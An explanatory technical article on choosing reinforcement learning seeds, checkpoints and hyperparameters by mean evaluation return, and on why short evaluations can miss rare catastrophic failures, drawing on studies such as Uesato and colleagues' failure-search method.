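# Choosing seeds and checkpoints by mean evaluation return in reinforcement learning

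## What is selected, and what the mean return measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Most projects produce dozens or thousands of versions of the program, and somebody has to choose one. The usual method is to run each version a few times and keep the one with the highest average reward. This is a sensible way to find a program that performs well most of the time. Whether it is a safe way depends on what the program does the rest of the time, which a few runs may not show.

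Suppose a small wheeled robot must cross a room to a target without hitting the walls. At every step, the robot observes where it is and moves in some direction. Its policy is the trained rule, usually a neural network, that maps what it observes to the action it takes. An episode is one run of that policy, from a start position until the robot arrives or runs out of time. Each step gives a reward, which is a number computed by a formula the designer wrote. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode.

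Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, teach experimental method with a simulated task of nearly this kind. Their agent starts from a fixed point in a maze and moves a fixed distance at each step, plus some random noise. It earns 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step. A discount factor γ of 0.95 makes a reward worth 5% less for each step of delay, so the return of an episode of T steps is

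G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T

The agent gets a nonzero reward only on the last step of the maze. If it finishes on its 20th step, its return is therefore 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38. Without the discount, it would earn as much from a route of 1,000 steps as from a route of 100.

Because the moves are noisy, the same policy earns different returns in different episodes. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the performance of a policy π as its expected return, J(π) = E[G], which is the average over all the episodes the policy could produce, weighted by their probability. Researchers can calculate J(π) exactly only in small problems with fully known dynamics. In other problems, they estimate it by running the policy for n episodes and averaging the returns. This average, the mean evaluation return, is an unbiased estimate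 of J(π) for a policy fixed in advance, but it can be far off when n is small.

### From a training run to a pool of candidates

Training starts from a policy that acts more or less at random, and the learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts it in response to the rewards. Chance affects both the network's initial weights and the experience the agent gets, which Patterson and colleagues liken to nature and nurture. A random seed is the number that fixes these chance events, so running the same algorithm with five seeds produces five different policies.

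The engineer also has to set some values, called hyperparameters, before training begins. One is the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. Since a policy can get worse during training as well as better, engineers save copies of it along the way, called checkpoints. Ten hyperparameter settings with five seeds each and 100 checkpoints per run make 5,000 candidates for the one robot.

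Write C for this pool and G₁(c), …, Gₙ(c) for the returns of candidate c in its n evaluation episodes. The selection procedure is then

score(c) = (G₁(c) + G₂(c) + … + Gₙ(c)) / n

kept policy = the c in C with the highest score(c)

With n = 5, scoring all 5,000 candidates takes 25,000 episodes, but each policy is scored on only five of them. In practice, few people compare all the candidates at once. Most keep the best checkpoint from each training run and compare those later. If they reuse the original scores, this two-stage selection finds the same maximum as a single comparison of the whole pool.

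The selection score is the mean evaluation return used to choose a seed or checkpoint. The chosen one tends to score lower on fresh episodes run after the choice, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

### Three rules in common software

The formula does not specify which policies receive a score or which episodes count towards it. Echevarrieta and colleagues reviewed several open-source libraries and found three answers, most of them hidden in the code as implementation details.

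The "last" rule keeps whatever policy exists when training stops. It involves no score.

The "train" rule keeps the policy with the highest mean return on episodes produced during training. Sample Factory and RL Games, two libraries built for fast simulation, use this rule and average over a fixed number of recent episodes. It requires no separate evaluation episodes, but the policy keeps changing while the training episodes accumulate, so the average blends several policies. The average for the robot's 40th checkpoint may include crossings that earlier versions made.

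The "validation" rule pauses training at intervals, runs the current policy on separate episodes, and keeps the policy with the best mean return so far. This version is closest to the formula above, but the extra episodes take computing time.

There is good evidence for preferring validation if the aim is a high mean return. Echevarrieta and colleagues compared the rules on seven simulated control tasks with 30 seeds each, training with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm. They gave validation five episodes per evaluation and kept the resources it used near 20% of those used for learning. In about 66% of its comparisons with each of the other rules, validation chose the policy with the higher mean return over 500 other start states. The comparison did not measure how often the chosen policies fail badly.

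The rule a user ends up with depends a good deal on defaults. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library of reinforcement learning algorithms, returns the last policy unless the user adds an evaluation routine, and even then it saves the best policy only if the user names a folder for it. Stable-Baselines3's *Callbacks* gives the routine's default settings as five episodes every 10,000 calls, in a separate test environment. A run of a million steps in one environment therefore scores 100 checkpoints on 500 episodes in total. With eight parallel copies of the environment, each call covers eight steps, so a run of the same length yields only 12 evaluations.

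Another default is that the policy acts deterministically during evaluation, without the random variation in its choices that it had in training. If the robot later runs with that variation switched back on, it will behave less steadily than it did when it was scored. The library can also stop training once the mean passes a threshold, because the model is then considered "good enough".

Other libraries save a best policy by default. PFRL does so after any evaluation whose mean return beats the previous record. According to PFRL's *Experiments*, its asynchronous training function evaluates for ten episodes every million steps by default, while its other functions with evaluation require the user to set the number of episodes. According to skrl's *Saving, loading and logging*, skrl saves the model with the highest mean total reward in a file named best_agent, along with about ten checkpoints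 taken at regular intervals. Those rewards probably come from training episodes, since skrl's *Agents* describes reward tracking as part of recording the agent's ordinary interaction. If so, skrl uses the train rule by default and PFRL uses the validation rule, although both give the saved file a name like "best".

Hyperparameters are also selected by mean return, sometimes more crudely. RL Baselines3 Zoo is a set of training scripts built on Stable-Baselines3. Its tuning routine, in *Source code for rl_zoo3.exp_manager*, trains one run per setting, without a fixed seed, and ranks the settings by the mean return at each run's last evaluation. A setting can therefore rank first because its single run was lucky. In a to-do note in the code, the developers propose to "eval each hyperparams several times to account for noisy evaluation".

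RL Baselines3 Zoo's *Enjoy a Trained Agent* explains that the command for recording a video uses the latest saved model unless the user adds an option to record the best one. An engineer who checks behaviour by watching the video may therefore see the robot cross the room ten times without trouble under a policy that nobody intends to use.

### Comparing algorithms, or choosing a policy

Testing whether one algorithm learns better than another takes many seeds, because a single run could be a fluke. Patterson and colleagues compare judging an algorithm by one trained agent to judging a subspecies of rat by one rat's trip through a maze. Each agent is only a sample of what its algorithm produces, so researchers need to study the whole distribution of agents, including those from bad runs.

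Even for that purpose, the mean alone can mislead. Patterson and colleagues show results for DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, on a task in which a car must get out of a valley. The agents take about 425 steps on average to reach the goal, but most need about 500 and some only 250, so hardly any agent is close to the mean.

An engineer who needs a single working policy for a warehouse robot can keep the 250-step agents from that spread and discard the others, because the task is to choose among candidates. Discarding agents would be a serious error in a comparison of algorithms, where Patterson and colleagues warn against dropping even a few outliers without good reason.

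A hidden tail, meaning rare and very bad outcomes that did not occur in the evaluation episodes, is most dangerous for the engineer. Suppose one of 30 trained robots drives into a wall at full speed once in 1,000 episodes. In a comparison of algorithms, that robot is one data point of 30, and its flaw has no effect after the experiment. If the engineer puts it into service at 200 crossings a day, it will crash about every five days, regardless of how safe the other 29 robots are or how good the average over seeds is.

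### Why reward and safety can come apart

The return includes only what the designer put into the reward. In the maze of Patterson and colleagues, a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was and carries no penalty, which is reasonable for a simulation about learning speed. Suppose the physical robot is given the same reward. One policy cuts close to a corner, hits the wall once per episode, and arrives on step 21, for a return of 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. A more careful policy takes a wide path and arrives on step 24, for about 0.31. The policy that hits the wall has the higher expected return, and more evaluation episodes would only confirm that ranking, because the reward ignores collisions.

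Penalising collisions helps, but the size of the penalty then determines how much damage is acceptable for a given gain in speed. For example, suppose that under a different reward, with no discounting, a careful policy earns 0.9 in every episode. A fast policy earns 1.0 in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and crashes in the remaining one, for a return of −99. The fast policy's expected return is 0.999 − 0.099 = 0.9, the same as the careful one's, even if the crash wrecks the robot or injures somebody. When returns are averaged, enough small delays count as much as one disaster, and the penalty determines how many are enough. A designer who chose −99 because training went smoothly with it may never have considered that number.

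Suppose the designer does think about it and gives an episode with a crash a return of −199. The fast policy's expected return drops to 0.8, so the careful policy now has the higher expected return. But the engineer selects a policy by its mean return over a handful of episodes, and the chance that five episodes of the fast policy contain no crash is 0.999⁵, or 99.5%. When there is no crash, the fast policy scores 1.0 against 0.9, and the engineer keeps it. A larger penalty would not change this, because the penalty affects the score only if a crash occurs during those episodes.

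These failures need different remedies. If the reward leaves out the walls, the designers need to change it or record collisions separately, often as a "cost". If the penalty is too small, somebody has to decide how bad a crash is. If the reward is right but the evaluation is too short, the remedy is to run more episodes or use a test that searches for situations where the agent crashes.

The example also combines two claims about selection that need separate evidence. The weaker claim is that the mean misses rare catastrophes, because a policy with a small failure probability passes a short evaluation about as easily as an otherwise identical safe policy. This follows from the arithmetic of small samples, but how small the probabilities and samples are in practice remains open. The stronger claim is that choosing the highest mean favours policies prone to catastrophe. If a fifth of the pool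 has a hidden tail of catastrophic returns, a choice unaffected by the tail will pick such a policy about a fifth of the time. The procedure favours risk only if it picks such policies more often than that.

In the example it does, because the fast robot gains its extra 0.1 by the same corner-cutting that causes its crashes. But that link between speed and danger was an assumption. If the crashes had come from something unrelated to speed, such as a sensor reading that the network handles badly, the two robots could have scored equally on ordinary episodes, and the highest mean would not have indicated either risk or safety. Careful driving could also earn more, if small scrapes are common and slow the robot down, and selecting by the mean would then tend to remove the dangerous policies. Which case holds depends on the task and the pool of candidates.

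## Training the candidates and measuring how far they differ

Choosing among candidates is worthwhile only if they differ. The robot's 5,000 candidates differ in seed, hyperparameter setting and checkpoint, and their scores also differ by chance.

These differences add up in a simple way. Suppose the engineer draws a candidate c at random from the pool and scores it on n episodes. The variance of the score, meaning its average squared distance from the pool's mean, is

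Var(score) = Var(J(c)) + (average of Var(G | c)) / n

Var(J(c)) measures how much the candidates' expected returns differ. Var(G | c) is the variance between episodes of a single policy, and its contribution to the variance in scores shrinks as n grows. Selection by the mean can gain only from differences in J(c). Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 for expected returns across the pool and 0.2 for a single policy's returns across episodes. With five episodes per candidate, about three quarters of the variance in scores then comes from chance variation between episodes.

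### Runs that differ only in their seed

Some researchers treated the seed as another setting to optimise. According to *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), several known codebases included a routine that searched for the best seed.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained an algorithm called TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves were so far apart that a standard statistical test gave p = 0.0016, as if they came from different algorithms. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that such a gap can occur, but not how often. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep reinforcement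 learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed, their own included, used five seeds or fewer. Some authors also reported only the best few of their runs.

Part of this spread comes from the code. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) reports that minor fixes to an agent's implementation significantly reduced the variation between seeds in continuous control, which includes HalfCheetah. Figures from 2017 may therefore overstate the spread a careful engineer would see today.

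Scores still vary between seeds in recent work. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a set of simulated robot tasks that record a cost for unsafe behaviour alongside the reward. They trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on the easiest version of eight tasks, then measured how the 95% confidence interval around the mean final score narrowed as they added seeds. The interval extended about 90% of the mean in either direction with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Adding more seeds after that narrowed it much less.

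Those figures are averages over tasks. With ten seeds, two of the navigation tasks were at about 5%. The hardest tasks stayed near 30% even with all 20 seeds, because agents occasionally failed to learn anything useful. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, and an experimenter who stopped at three would have had no sign that further runs would vary more.

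These intervals measure uncertainty about an algorithm's average performance. Adding seeds makes the estimate of that average more precise, but it does not make the trained policies more alike. An engineer who trains 20 robots instead of two has candidates that differ from one another just as much, and is more likely to get both an excellent policy and a strange one. The percentages also average reward and cost together, so they don't show how far the seeds differed in unsafe behaviour alone.

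### Chance within one trained policy

Seeds may appear to differ when they do not. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained three algorithms (a2c, acktr and ppo2) with ten seeds each on five Atari games, using a common library with its default settings. They had each of the 150 trained policies play 100 games and plotted the full distribution of its scores, whereas most earlier work had summarised a policy in one number.

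In some cases, all ten seeds had nearly the same wide distribution of returns, so a ranking based on a few games per seed would have been almost entirely luck.

The scores of ppo2 on Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball, covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level. The mean was 209.3, with a standard error of 3.2. The standard error measures how well the mean is known, so a single game could still score far from 209.3. If the figure covers all 1,000 games, the scores had a standard deviation of about 100 points, and a mean over five games would have a standard error of about 45.

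On Q\*bert, the scores of policies trained with a2c had two peaks, one fairly low and one fairly high, and the mean of 2,425 fell among the least common scores. The other two algorithms did not produce this pattern, so the game alone cannot explain it. Scores on Space Invaders also had two peaks, but only when pooled across all ten seeds.

An engineer can avoid the bad results by choosing a policy from the upper peak if the two peaks come from different policies, but not if each policy produces both peaks. The engineer can't tell which is the case from the mean over all the games.

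The experiment shows that a policy can seldom score near its own mean. The spread in scores arose without the randomly repeated actions that researchers often add to Atari games to make them less predictable. However, a low score on Q\*bert is not a catastrophe, and 100 games per policy would usually miss a failure that happens once in 1,000.

### How far a policy falls back during training

Echevarrieta and colleagues, who compared the last, train and validation rules, also measured in the most detail how candidates from a single run differ. For every policy that Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) produced during training, they used the mean return over 500 episodes as the ground truth.

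They express the fall-back at a given moment as

δ = (J_best − J_now) / (J_best − min(J_now, J_average))

J_best is the return of the best policy in the run so far, J_now is the return of the current policy, and J_average is the mean return of all policies so far. A value of 0 means that the current policy is the best yet, and a value of 1 means that its return has fallen to the run's average or below.

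The median fall-back ranged from 0.02 on a lunar landing task to 0.44 on Walker2d, in which a two-legged figure has to walk. Tasks with more complicated physics generally had larger values. Echevarrieta and colleagues also divided each run into early, learning and final phases. The median was below 0.5 in 18 of the 21 combinations of task and phase, so severe collapses were fairly uncommon.

The rules differed most where the fall-back was large. The table gives the share of comparisons each rule won, leaving out ties.

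| Comparison | Fall-back below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation beats last | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Validation beats train | 75% | 88% | 92% |
| Train beats last | 44% | 61% | 80% |

The train rule did poorly because it blends several versions of the policy and scores them on the same episodes that PPO uses for its updates. In the plotted runs, the training average often rose smoothly while the 500-episode means clearly dropped, or it fell only later.

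A rule can win often but only by small margins. Echevarrieta and colleagues also computed a selection accuracy, which is 0 if a rule picks the worst policy of the run and 1 if it picks the best. For validation, they defined the best policy as the best one the run could have reached if the time spent on evaluation had gone into more training. The median accuracy was at least 0.75 in all 21 combinations for validation, and in 20 of 21 for each of the other rules. The scale is lenient because the worst policy in a run may be barely better than random. Even so, keeping the last policy usually lost only part of the achievable return.

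Two details make validation look somewhat better here than it might in a new project. The researchers chose five episodes per evaluation and a limit on computing time because this combination gave the highest accuracy on the same runs. (They tuned the train rule the same way, and the choice made little difference.) They also reused the same five start states for every checkpoint in a run, so no checkpoint scored well just because it drew easy ones. Stable-Baselines3 draws new start states at each evaluation by default.

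Ranking the policies by their mean return over five episodes gave roughly the same order as ranking them over 500. The rank correlation between the two, where 1 means identical orders, averaged between 0.84 and 0.98 depending on the task. But each ordering includes policies from untrained to finished, and those extremes are easy to tell apart. A selection rule has to separate the top few policies, and a high correlation over the whole run does not guarantee that five episodes are enough for that.

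A more important limitation for safety is that every result in the experiment treats the policy with the higher mean return as the better one. On Walker2d, a fall ends the episode, so the policy loses only the reward it would have earned by walking on. A policy that moves faster but falls more often can therefore count as the correct choice. Rarer failures might not appear at all, since a policy that crashes once in 1,000 episodes has a 61% chance of completing 500 without a crash. The validation rule could do best in every comparison in the table and still select the more dangerous of two policies.

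The experiment covers one algorithm in simulation. Echevarrieta and colleagues argue that the amount of fall-back determines which rule works, whatever algorithm produced it. That is plausible, but they have not yet tested it on algorithms that learn from stored experience, which can update the policy many more times per environment step.

### Equal means, different neighbours

A single training update can lower a policy's return. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) took 600 policies for a simulated four-legged robot, from three algorithms with 20 seeds each and ten checkpoints per seed. They made 1,000 successors of each policy by separately applying one more update to it with a different random batch of data each time, then ran each successor once.

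The simulator was deterministic, the policies acted without randomness, and every run began from the same state. Any difference in return therefore came from the update. Rahn and colleagues call the result the post-update return distribution. To measure its bad end, they use the left-tail probability

LTP = P(0 ≤ R < ½ · mode(R))

where R is the return after the update and the mode is its most common value. The LTP is thus the chance that one small update costs the policy more than half of its usual return.

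Policies with about the same mean return differed widely on this measure. Hardly any updates damaged some policies, while up to roughly 10% of the updates to others led to unexpectedly poor returns. As an example, Rahn and colleagues describe two policies that earned similar returns controlling a one-legged hopping robot. One hopped upright and stayed stable under updates, and the other had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but prone to failure.

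A comparison of successful and failing successors of the same policy showed that the two typically collected reward at almost exactly the same rate for most of the episode, until the failing one made a sudden misstep. The walking robot fell over, which ended the episode. The running robot got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered.

This is close to the pattern that makes a hidden tail hard to detect, but the left-tail probability (LTP) describes what happens if training continues for one more step. A deployed policy receives no more updates, so an LTP of 10% does not mean that it will fail in 10% of its episodes. Rahn and colleagues suggest that a policy with a low LTP may also cope better with unexpected disturbances during deployment. If they are right, a high LTP is a warning sign that does not show up in the mean return. Their experiments do not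 test this on a physical robot.

Policies with equal mean returns can differ in how fragile they are. This supports the weaker claim about selection, that choosing by mean return fails to screen out risky policies. The hopping robot with the fast, unstable gait suggests the stronger claim, that it favours them. But that robot's policy was one of a pair chosen for illustration, and the two had similar returns, so choosing by mean return would not have favoured either.

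Rahn and colleagues also blended the network weights of pairs of policies in varying proportions and measured the return of each blend. When both policies came from the same run, the return almost never collapsed, even if hundreds of thousands of updates separated them. It collapsed far more often when the policies came from runs with different seeds. They conjecture that each run specialises in one family of behaviours.

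If so, the robot's 5,000 candidates vary less than one might expect from so many. The 100 checkpoints of one run may all cross the room in much the same way, and if one cuts corners, many of the others could too. They would not all be equally fragile, since policies from the same run could differ a great deal in LTP. Rahn and colleagues found a way to move from a fragile policy to a steadier one. Before accepting an update, they estimated the average of the worst returns that could follow it, and rejected the update if that average had dropped too far. Within 40 training steps, this lowered the LTP more than ordinary training did.

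### Settings that suit only the seeds they were tuned on

The hyperparameter setting can matter more than the seed. Henderson and colleagues trained PPO on HalfCheetah with two layers of 64 units and got a mean return of 2,201 over five runs. With layers of 400 and 300 units and everything else unchanged, the mean was −1,180. Tomilin and colleagues found in 2026 that lowering PPO's clip range, which limits the size of each update, from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three safety methods on a block-pushing task from 25–34 to about 81.

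*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that the choice of hyperparameters caused more variation than the seed across all the settings tried, but that the two were about equal among the best quarter of settings. So once an engineer has discarded the poor settings, a good result may owe as much to the seed as to the setting.

That makes it easy to mistake a lucky seed for a good setting. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, tested how often this happens by tuning settings on one group of seeds and then training again with new ones. The table shows results for PPO on Acrobot, a task of swinging a two-link pendulum upwards, where lower numbers are better. DEHB is a tuning program that tries many settings in short runs and continues with the promising ones. Random search tries settings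 at random.

| Seeds used for tuning | DEHB: tuning seeds | DEHB: new seeds | Random search: tuning seeds | Random search: new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

DEHB found settings that scored slightly better during tuning than those from random search, but its settings then did more than four times worse on new seeds. Random search's settings held up much better. A stronger optimiser may be better at finding settings that exploit the peculiarities of a few seeds, although the results vary too much from task to task to establish that. On three harder robot tasks and three video games, DEHB was the most consistent of the methods tested.

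Tuning on more seeds did not reliably help either. Random search did better with three seeds than with one, but with more than three, its results on new seeds generally got worse and sometimes became much more erratic. Eimer and colleagues suggest this is because judging every setting on many seeds makes the search considerably harder.

Eimer and colleagues also noticed that some of the best individual runs came from unstable settings whose typical run was poor. An engineer who keeps the highest-scoring policy may well be keeping a policy from one of these runs. They did not examine whether such policies also fail more often in service.

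Later work is consistent with their findings but adds little new evidence. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments that each chose settings on a limited number of seeds and then evaluated them on 250. The conclusions varied between experiments even when each experiment used 100 seeds to choose settings, and they varied more with three. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), which covers machine learning more broadly, cites work from 2023 for its warning that settings tuned on very few seeds often do poorly on unseen ones.

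Some researchers now routinely use separate seeds for tuning and evaluation. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) describes tuning on four seeds and then training again on ten new ones for the reported results. In *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the tuning seeds start at an offset of 100,000 so that they cannot overlap with the evaluation seeds.

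Training with fresh seeds gives an unbiased estimate of how well a setting trains new policies, but it does not evaluate the policy the engineer already has. If the robot's best policy came from a lucky training run, its weights keep the benefit of that luck, and the robot will go on crossing the room just as well. The benefit is lost when the engineer trains again with the same setting, perhaps because the robot has a new sensor. Luck in the evaluation episodes is lost as soon as the robot starts work. The score used to choose the policy includes both kinds of luck, and the engineer can separate them only by running more episodes with that same policy.

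## Scoring each candidate with a limited number of episodes

Running more episodes makes the mean more precise. For rare failures, what matters first is whether one happens during the evaluation at all. Suppose each episode of a policy contains a catastrophic failure with probability p, independently of the others. An episode then goes well with probability 1 − p, and the chance that all n episodes go well is

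P(no failure in n episodes) = (1 − p)ⁿ

We can also use the formula to find how large p could still be after n episodes without a failure. If we rule out values of p that would give such a record less than 5% of the time, the largest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, this upper limit on p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

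| Episodes (n) | Chance of no failure if p is 1 in 100 | Chance of no failure if p is 1 in 1,000 | Rule of three: p may still be | Exact 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 99.5% | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 30% | 26% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 36.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The approximation is rough for five episodes, but both figures allow for frequent crashes. A robot that crashes in almost half of its episodes could still complete five crossings without crashing.

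A whole pool is no easier to screen than a single candidate. Suppose 1,000 of the robot's 5,000 candidates crash once in 1,000 episodes on average, and the other 4,000 never crash. Running five episodes per candidate would expose about five of the 1,000 that can crash. If the engineer removed those five, the share of the pool that can crash would fall from 20% to 19.9%.

### Choices that decide which failures can appear

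The number of episodes is usually a compromise between precision and computing time. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) carefully explain how they chose their number. Their task is a simulated lunar landing in which one controller fires the main engine and another fires the side thrusters. They use the validation rule, evaluating every 100 training episodes and stopping training after 50 evaluations without a new best mean.

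Returns in this task vary a lot and cluster around two values, so a few favourable starts can raise the mean enough to save a worse checkpoint and postpone the end of training. To find out how many seeds would prevent this, Simmons and colleagues ran a selection of agents on 100 fixed seeds at every checkpoint. Wherever the mean rose from one checkpoint to the next, they applied a paired t-test to the first ten seeds, then 20, and so on. With 50 seeds, they could distinguish improvements of the usual size from chance at the 5% level, so they adopted 50.

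That calibration applies to the mean and does not protect against rare failures. A crash ends the episode with −100 points, and a landing near the centre of the pad ends it with +100. A policy that crashes once in 100 episodes therefore loses only about two points of mean return. The average scores of trained teams in this task ranged from roughly 170 to 280. The same policy also has a 61% chance of completing 50 episodes without a crash.

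The engineer can make the comparison fairer by giving every candidate the same start states. Suppose the robot's return has a standard deviation of 0.2 between episodes, as before, and three quarters of the variance comes from start positions that help or hinder all candidates equally. With five fresh starts each, the difference between the scores of two equally good candidates has a standard deviation of about 0.13. With the same five starts for both, the shared part cancels and the standard deviation falls to about 0.06. The engineer would need four times as many episodes to match that precision with fresh starts.

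But fixed starts can repeatedly hide the same failure. If the robot crashes only from an awkward corner that makes up 1% of start positions, five fixed starts have a 95% chance of missing it, and if they do, they miss it at every checkpoint. Five fresh starts at each of 100 checkpoints would include the corner at least once with a probability above 99%. A crash there would unfairly lower the mean of the checkpoint being tested, but it would reveal that the corner is dangerous. An engineer who reads only the means would reject that checkpoint and keep another with the same flaw.

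If the simulator and the policy are both deterministic, repeating an episode from the same start produces the same return. For this reason, Simmons and colleagues ran their deterministic agents only once from each start.

When a policy assigns probabilities to actions, its failure rate can depend on whether it samples from them or always takes the most likely action. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) found that a simulated racing car crashed about half as often when it always took the most likely action as when it sampled. Evaluating a policy in one mode can therefore misjudge its risk in the other by about a factor of two.

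Finally, a time limit cuts off failures that develop slowly. The lunar landings last at most 750 steps, or 15 seconds, and an episode that runs out of time gets neither the landing bonus nor the crash penalty. A lander about to crash at step 750 therefore avoids the penalty. The failure probability p also depends on the length of the episode. If the risk at each step is a constant h, an episode of T steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ, so doubling a short episode nearly doubles p. An evaluation with ten-second crossings is therefore weak evidence of how reliable a robot will be when it runs all day.

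### The humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes

Uesato and colleagues were the first to show clearly that ordinary testing can miss catastrophic failures in trained agents. They used two simulated tasks, with five agents for each. In one, a car had to drive along a randomly generated track, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. In the other, a humanoid had to stay standing for up to 1,000 steps and failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres.

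The median car failed about once in 1,000 episodes. The median humanoid failed about once in 110,000, and the five ranged from one in 60,000 to one in 180,000. Training each humanoid had taken fewer than 300,000 episodes. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the median humanoid fall even once, which is more than the whole of training. On average, the first fall would take 77 hours of simulation to find. (Their appendix gives the chance of seeing no failure in 2/p episodes as over 50%, but this is a slip. The formula gives 14%.)

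The researchers wanted to study rare failures, so they first picked the most reliable version of each humanoid with the method described below. A checkpoint taken at random would probably have fallen more often.

In a second experiment, the researchers tried to find the most reliable of 50 checkpoints spread over one humanoid's training, excluding the beginning. At the end of random testing, 36 had no recorded failures, so the researchers could not rank them and had to pick one at random. Even after 500,000 episodes, presumably about 10,000 per checkpoint, random testing had not identified the best checkpoints.

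The 36 were not equally safe. A separate measurement with 160,000 episodes per checkpoint, which took 231 days of processor time, found failures in 48 of the 50, so at least 34 of the 36 humanoids with clean records do sometimes fall.

This experiment ranked checkpoints by recorded failures, not by mean return. Ranking by mean return would hardly ever produce a tie among the 36, because the humanoid earns reward in proportion to the height of its head, and some checkpoints stand slightly taller than others. But that ranking would depend on posture in episodes without a fall, and the experiment does not show whether posture is related to the risk of falling. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a short evaluation fails to screen out risky policies, but it does not show whether choosing the highest mean makes selecting a risky policy more likely.

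The long measurement also showed that reliability rose and fell during training, and that the final checkpoint was not among the safest. Uesato and colleagues note that expected return, by contrast, usually climbs fairly steadily. They suggest that failures occur too rarely in training for the learning algorithm to reduce them, so the failure probability drifts while the return improves.

### Learning where to look from weaker agents

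They run the test episodes from start states that are likely to cause failures. To find these states, they train a predictor on episodes already recorded during training, when earlier versions of the agent failed far more often. The agent being tested fails once in 110,000 episodes, so its own episodes would provide almost no failures to learn from.

The predictor f is a network that estimates the probability of failure from a start state x and a description of the agent: how far training had progressed and how much random noise was added to its actions. Uesato and colleagues trained it on the last 200,000 training episodes for the humanoid and the last 150,000 for the car, leaving out earlier episodes, when the agents failed at almost everything.

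To find a single failure, they draw 10,000 start states for the humanoid (1,000 for the car), run an episode only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat until the agent fails. Evaluating the predictor takes almost no time compared with running an episode. With this search, the median humanoid fell after 33 episodes instead of 110,000, and the median car crashed after five instead of 1,000. Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 61 times faster for the humanoid and 27 times faster for the car.

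Knowing that a policy can fail does not reveal how often it fails, and episodes from hand-picked bad starts would exaggerate the rate. To estimate p without that bias, the method works as follows:

1. Draw a start state x in the ordinary way.
2. Keep it with probability √f(x). Otherwise, draw again.
3. Run the policy from the state kept.
4. If the policy fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.

After T runs, the estimate is

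estimated p = Z × (running total) / T

where Z is the average of √f(x) over a large number of ordinary start states. The method is a form of importance sampling, in which a tester samples important cases more often and then gives each one less weight. The square root comes from minimising the variance of the estimate when chance also affects whether a risky start ends in failure.

Suppose 1% of the robot's start positions are in a tight corner, and it crashes from there one time in ten and never from anywhere else. The true p is then 0.001. Let √f be 1 in the corner and 0.01 elsewhere. The test keeps every corner start and one in 100 of the others, so about half the runs begin in the corner and the robot crashes in about one run out of 20. Z is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02, so each crash counts as 0.02 of a crash. Multiplying 1/20 by 0.02 gives the correct value of 0.001, and the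 estimate is based on about 50 times as many crashes as the same number of runs would produce without this filtering.

The predictor in this example is wrong because it treats a crash from the corner as certain. The estimate is still right, because any error in f changes both how often a start is tested and how much its failure counts, and the two changes cancel. A poor predictor makes the method slower but does not bias it, as long as f is above zero for every start that can lead to failure.

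In practice, a low value can be nearly as bad as zero. Suppose the robot also crashes once in 1,000 episodes from ordinary positions, which doubles the true p to about 0.002. The test rarely runs those positions, so 500 runs have a 78% chance of containing no such crash. The estimate will then usually be near 0.001, half the true value. If one such crash does occur, it counts as about two crashes and raises the estimate to around 0.005, so the estimate is right on average even though it is too low most of the time.

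Uesato and colleagues have some evidence that their predictor did not badly neglect any kind of failure in their tasks. They repeated the estimates many times and compared them with very long random tests. To get within a factor of three of the true failure probability with 95% confidence, their method needed 15,000 episodes for the humanoid, compared with 510,000 for random testing, and 750 for the car, compared with 11,000. The estimates would have scattered much more if the predictor had badly neglected some kind of failure. When they used the method to choose among the 50 checkpoints, it picked one more than three times as reliable as the one random testing picked.

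The main assumption is that earlier versions of an agent fail in ways related to how the final version fails. If training removes all the old failures and introduces a new one, the predictor will select the wrong situations to test. Something like this happened with a simpler method, in which the researchers reran the start states that had caused failures during training. This method usually found a fall sooner than random testing did, but one of the five humanoids no longer fell from any of those states, even though it still fell from others.

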